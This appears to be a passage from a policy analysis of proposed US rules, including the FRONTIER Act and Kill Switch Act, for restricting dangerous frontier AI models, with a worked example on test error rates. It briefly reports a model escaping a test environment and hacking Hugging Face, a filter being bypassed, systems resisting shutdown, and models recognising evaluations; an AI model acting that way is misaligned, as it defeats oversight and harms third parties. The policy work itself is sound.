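The first figure prevents officials from restricting a weak model merely because its rivals are worse. Under the second, the trigger lapses automatically once an open-weight model succeeds more than half the time, because no model can double that score. Officials would need to replace the tests before then if they still wanted to single out better models.

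Drafters also need to take care over which models the trigger covers. The FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that number but not lower it, so they could never extend the Act to a small specialised model.

### The test and the second team

The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before the Secretary makes a formal finding, but only if the Secretary has published relevant methods. A Secretary who publishes no methods can therefore make the finding without an assessment. A rule should instead allow lasting restrictions only after the methods are public. The methods should specify the test conditions, and sensitive test questions should go in a confidential annex.

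Independent verification organisations licensed by Commerce would do much of the testing under the bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that each of the largest developers would have to retain one, and that the organisation must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Only a few companies would have such a tester, because the requirement covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

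Anthropic's draft also contains a 72-hour duty, but its evaluators would only have to register with Commerce. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told reporters that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Bond raters and car inspectors have done this. The FRONTIER Act also lets the developer choose its verifier, but the verifier loses its licence if a model it approved proves inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

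That penalty could make verifiers too cautious. They would lose their licence for missing a danger, while the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits and imposes no comparable penalty for a false alarm. Officials would then receive more warnings about harmless models.

Neither bill requires a second team to confirm a result. That is reasonable for an emergency hold but not for a restriction that may last months, because one test is weaker evidence than it appears. The worked case below shows how much weaker it is.

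### Who decides, and by when

No single official should test a model, decide what to do about it and review that decision. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the June executive order because, on its reading, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and rules on whether a particular model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

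The FRONTIER Act repeats the problem at a higher level. The Commerce Secretary makes the finding, issues the order, and holds the hearing where the developer contests it. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but may ignore the advice. As in June, no other department has to agree.

Anthropic's draft separates the roles cleanly by giving the decision to a judge. Critics object that this would be too hard to use. The main difficulty would be proving to a judge that a disaster was imminent, possibly on the strength of one classified test. Speed is a smaller problem, since American judges can issue a temporary order within hours. Hashim's complaint that the draft makes blocking harder than it is today also applies to the FRONTIER Act, since both would replace a letter that needs no published finding with a much more demanding process, though a procedure is meant to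 add some difficulty.

A workable rule would let one official impose a short hold alone but require a second department and an independent reviewer before a lasting restriction. The reviewer could be a judge or a panel with security clearances and technical staff.

Deadlines matter as much as who decides, because a developer can lose its market while it waits. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer 10 days to ask for a hearing and the Secretary 30 days to rule on the request. The Kill Switch Act allows 48 hours to petition and five days for an answer, but an unanswered petition counts as refused, which rewards officials for doing nothing. For a hosted model, a missed deadline should end the hold, since officials can impose a new one if they find better evidence. That default would be dangerous for weights the developer is waiting to publish, so a missed deadline there should send the case straight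 to a judge.

### Interim measures

Officials need measures they can take between the first alarming result and a firm conclusion. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order can cover only particular users, uses or means of access to a model, or apply only while a named safeguard is missing. The June letter distinguished only between Americans and foreigners, and Anthropic couldn't tell them apart.

A narrow order works only if the company can carry it out. The most useful part of the Kill Switch Act addresses this. It would require developers to be able to cut off particular users, and would have officials consider requiring them to be able to slow a system down, disable a single capability or move customers to an earlier version. A company that had already built these controls could switch off long unattended hacking tasks on a Friday evening without interrupting anyone else's work.

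However, the bill's emergency power is poorly suited to acting on test results. An order requires a "covered incident" outside structured testing, such as a system resisting a lawful shutdown or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people. The sponsors present the bill as an answer to the Fable 5 episode, but in that case Amazon's researchers had found a way past a filter, and no covered incident had followed. In the other event they cite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and then hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI could argue that this began inside a test.

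Interim orders can also hinder repair of the safeguard. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend a developer's internal use of its own model, with no automatic exception for the staff who would fix the safeguard or the outside testers who would check the fix. The June control covered both groups. A drafter should write exemptions for repair and testing into the rule itself, because an official writing an order in a hurry may leave them out.

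Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers every version made by changing the restricted weights, and later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. This prevents the developer from avoiding the order by renaming the product. But it would also cover a small, harmless model that the developer had trained to summarise documents by copying the larger one. The order should stop applying to such a model as soon as it passes the test that the larger model failed.

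### Notice, reasons and appeal

The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to give the developer notice and a chance to cure the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. In that case the Secretary must serve a written explanation of the urgency with the order. Every order must identify the model, the source of the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any repair that would help. At a hearing, the developer sees all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Under these rules, Anthropic would have received the written evidence it lacked in June.

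The public would learn less than Congress, which receives each order within three days. The Secretary has to publish only final orders, their renewals and decisions to lift restrictions, so a provisional order could affect millions of users for six weeks with no published reasons. The Kill Switch Act requires the developer to notify users, as far as practicable, of an order and its effect on them, and a drafter could combine that duty with these publication rules.

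Court review is the weakest part of the FRONTIER Act. Except on constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The June controls lasted eighteen days, so under the bill they could have begun and ended in the provisional stage, and no judge could have considered whether the evidence supported them. The Center for American Progress wants much more than this. A customer such as Legion LegalTech would have had even less recourse, because only the developer can ask for a hearing.

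The federal district court in Washington can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions under that standard, so a developer with a better test might still lose if the Secretary's test is reasonable. An independent technical panel could review the tests themselves, and requiring it to rule within 14 days of a hold would make its decision timely.

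The bill would also become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent another improvised letter. But an official could cite another ground, such as diversion to foreign military intelligence, which was one of the legal grounds available in June. The bill covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a developer could sue and argue that the stated ground was a pretext. It would be safer for the bill to define the restrictions it covers by what they do to a model, whatever reason the official gives.

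### Expiry and the condition for release

A final order under the FRONTIER Act lapses after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. This is stricter than the rule for renewing patent secrecy orders. But the Secretary still decides both the original order and the renewal, so a second team should have to repeat the test after the first 90 days.

The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it, and has 14 days to answer an application to lift it. These requirements would have helped in June. But the bill doesn't stop a Secretary from setting a vague condition, such as "alignment" with national interests. An outsider should be able to check whether a condition has been met, for example that two teams of experienced testers, working for 200 hours each, fail to get past the repaired safeguard. The condition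 should address only the danger described in the finding, and not demand early access to the company's next model.

A restriction should also end when it no longer protects anyone. If a freely downloadable model reaches the same score, officials should have to justify keeping the order, even if the restricted model is as dangerous as before.

### One alarming result, worked through

Suppose a government laboratory tests a hosted model on general sale. It finds that ordinary customers can get the model to take over well-defended company networks. Officials think, from experience, that 10% of similar models are dangerous in this way. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

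Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 170 flagged models are dangerous, so this one has a 47% chance of being dangerous. The test is right about most models, but false alarms outnumber correct flags because harmless models are nine times as common as dangerous ones.

A second, independent test of equal quality would flag 64 of the 80 dangerous models and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. A model with two positive results therefore has an 88% chance of being dangerous. If the second result is negative, the chance is 16%.

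Whether to act depends on what action costs. A restriction is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

where p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm that the restriction would avert if it is, and C is the restriction's cost. A short hold on the affected function costs $0.5 billion in lost work and averts $1.5 billion of harm if the danger is real. A lasting control costs $6 billion and averts $8 billion.

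| Measure | Justified when the chance of danger exceeds | After one positive (47%) | After two positives (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hold | 33% | Expected gain of $0.2bn | Expected gain of $0.8bn |
| Lasting control | 75% | Expected loss of $2.2bn | Expected gain of $1.0bn |
| Lasting control, once a rival open-weight model cuts the averted harm to $6bn | 100% | Expected loss of $3.2bn | Expected loss of $0.7bn |

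Officials should impose the hold on the first result and use it to get the second test done. One result does not justify a lasting control. In this example, 57% of models put on hold would pass the second test and return to normal sale. Those holds would not be mistakes, because a hold does more good than harm on average, but journalists and the developer would probably call them mistakes. An agency that expects this criticism can explain its reasoning in advance.

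Now suppose the second test confirms the danger, and a foreign laboratory releases an equally capable open-weight model in the same week. Attackers who can't use the restricted model will use the other one, so the control averts only $6 billion in harm. Even if the danger were certain, the control would only break even, and at 88% it loses money. Although the original finding was correct, officials should choose something cheaper, such as a better filter and help for companies that need to patch their systems.

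The answer is sensitive to the inputs. If officials have overestimated the harm that a lasting control averts, and the true figure is below about $6.8 billion, two positive results no longer justify the control. If testers become over-cautious and wrongly flag 20% of harmless models instead of 10%, a model with one positive result has a 31% chance of being dangerous, which is slightly too low to justify even the short hold.

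The starting estimate matters most. If only 2% of such models are dangerous, two positive results mean a 57% chance that the tested model is dangerous, which is too low for the lasting control. If 30% are, a single positive result puts the chance at 77%, and an official could impose the lasting control without the second test. Nobody has good data on the true figure, and an official who already distrusts a company can easily choose the higher estimate. A rule should therefore require the second test for every lasting control, however confident the official feels.

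The losses are also hard to estimate. They should include both the product itself and the testing that other developers will avoid after seeing what this one lost after a bad result. Officials' figures will often be wrong, but writing them down lets reviewers see which number the decision depended on.

### When two tests are really one

The rise from 47% to 88% assumes that, for any given model, the two tests' errors are independent. The errors can be correlated even when separate laboratories run the tests, if both use the same elicitation method.

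A second laboratory that borrows the first one's scaffolding, automatic grader or tasks will probably repeat its false alarms. The scaffolding may give the model part of the solution, the grader may count a harmless crash as a break-in, or the tasks may have appeared in the model's training data. The second laboratory will also miss the same dangers if it reuses prompts that don't bring out an ability, so a second reassuring result from the same method adds little evidence of safety.

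If the second test always copied the first result, a second positive would add no information and the chance of danger would stay at 47%. Suppose instead that, because the tests share material, the second copies the first result in half of all cases and is independent in the other half. A dangerous model flagged by the first test then has a 90% chance of being flagged again, while a harmless one has a 55% chance. Two positives now give only a 59% chance of danger, which is too low for the lasting control. In this example, the control stops being worthwhile once the second test copies the first result in more than about one case in six.

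A useful second team therefore chooses its own tasks, builds its own scaffolding and has people check the model's output. It needs to know what ability the first team reported and which version of the model that team tested, but it should see the first team's prompts only after finishing its own work. It can then rerun the first test. A successful rerun shows that the first team reported its result honestly, but officials shouldn't count it as a second positive result.

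The two teams' results cannot be completely independent, because both teams test the same model, which may identify both exercises as tests, and because the field has few experts and even fewer good cyber ranges. Officials can allow for this by asking for a clearer margin over the threshold when the two methods overlap.

### A checklist for judging a reclassification

An official, a judge or a journalist can ask these questions about any decision to restrict a model. A lasting control needs a "yes" to every question, but a short hold may be proper without a second test, and sometimes without advance notice.

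1. Had officials published the threshold before they saw the result?
2. Does the order name the version that the testers examined, and state what happens to its successors?
3. Does the record give the tools, the number of attempts, the token budget and the scores with and without safeguards?
4. Did the testers run the same tasks on the best open-weight model and on comparable products already on sale?
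5. Did a second team, with its own tasks and elicitation, reach the same conclusion?
6. Did somebody other than the testers make the decision, and did a second department agree to it?
7. Did officials write down how likely they thought the danger was, how much harm the restriction would avert and what it would cost?
8. Did they consider a narrower measure, and explain why it would not work?
9. Did the developer see the evidence and have a chance to repair the problem before the restriction, or receive a written reason why it could not wait?
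10. Can the developer and affected customers get a prompt ruling from someone independent of the official who issued the order?
11. Have officials published their reasons, and justified anything they left out?
12. Will the restriction lapse on a stated date unless officials make a new finding?
13. Could an outsider check whether the developer has met the condition for release, and does that condition concern only the danger in the finding?
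14. Have officials applied the same threshold to every developer whose model gets a similar result?
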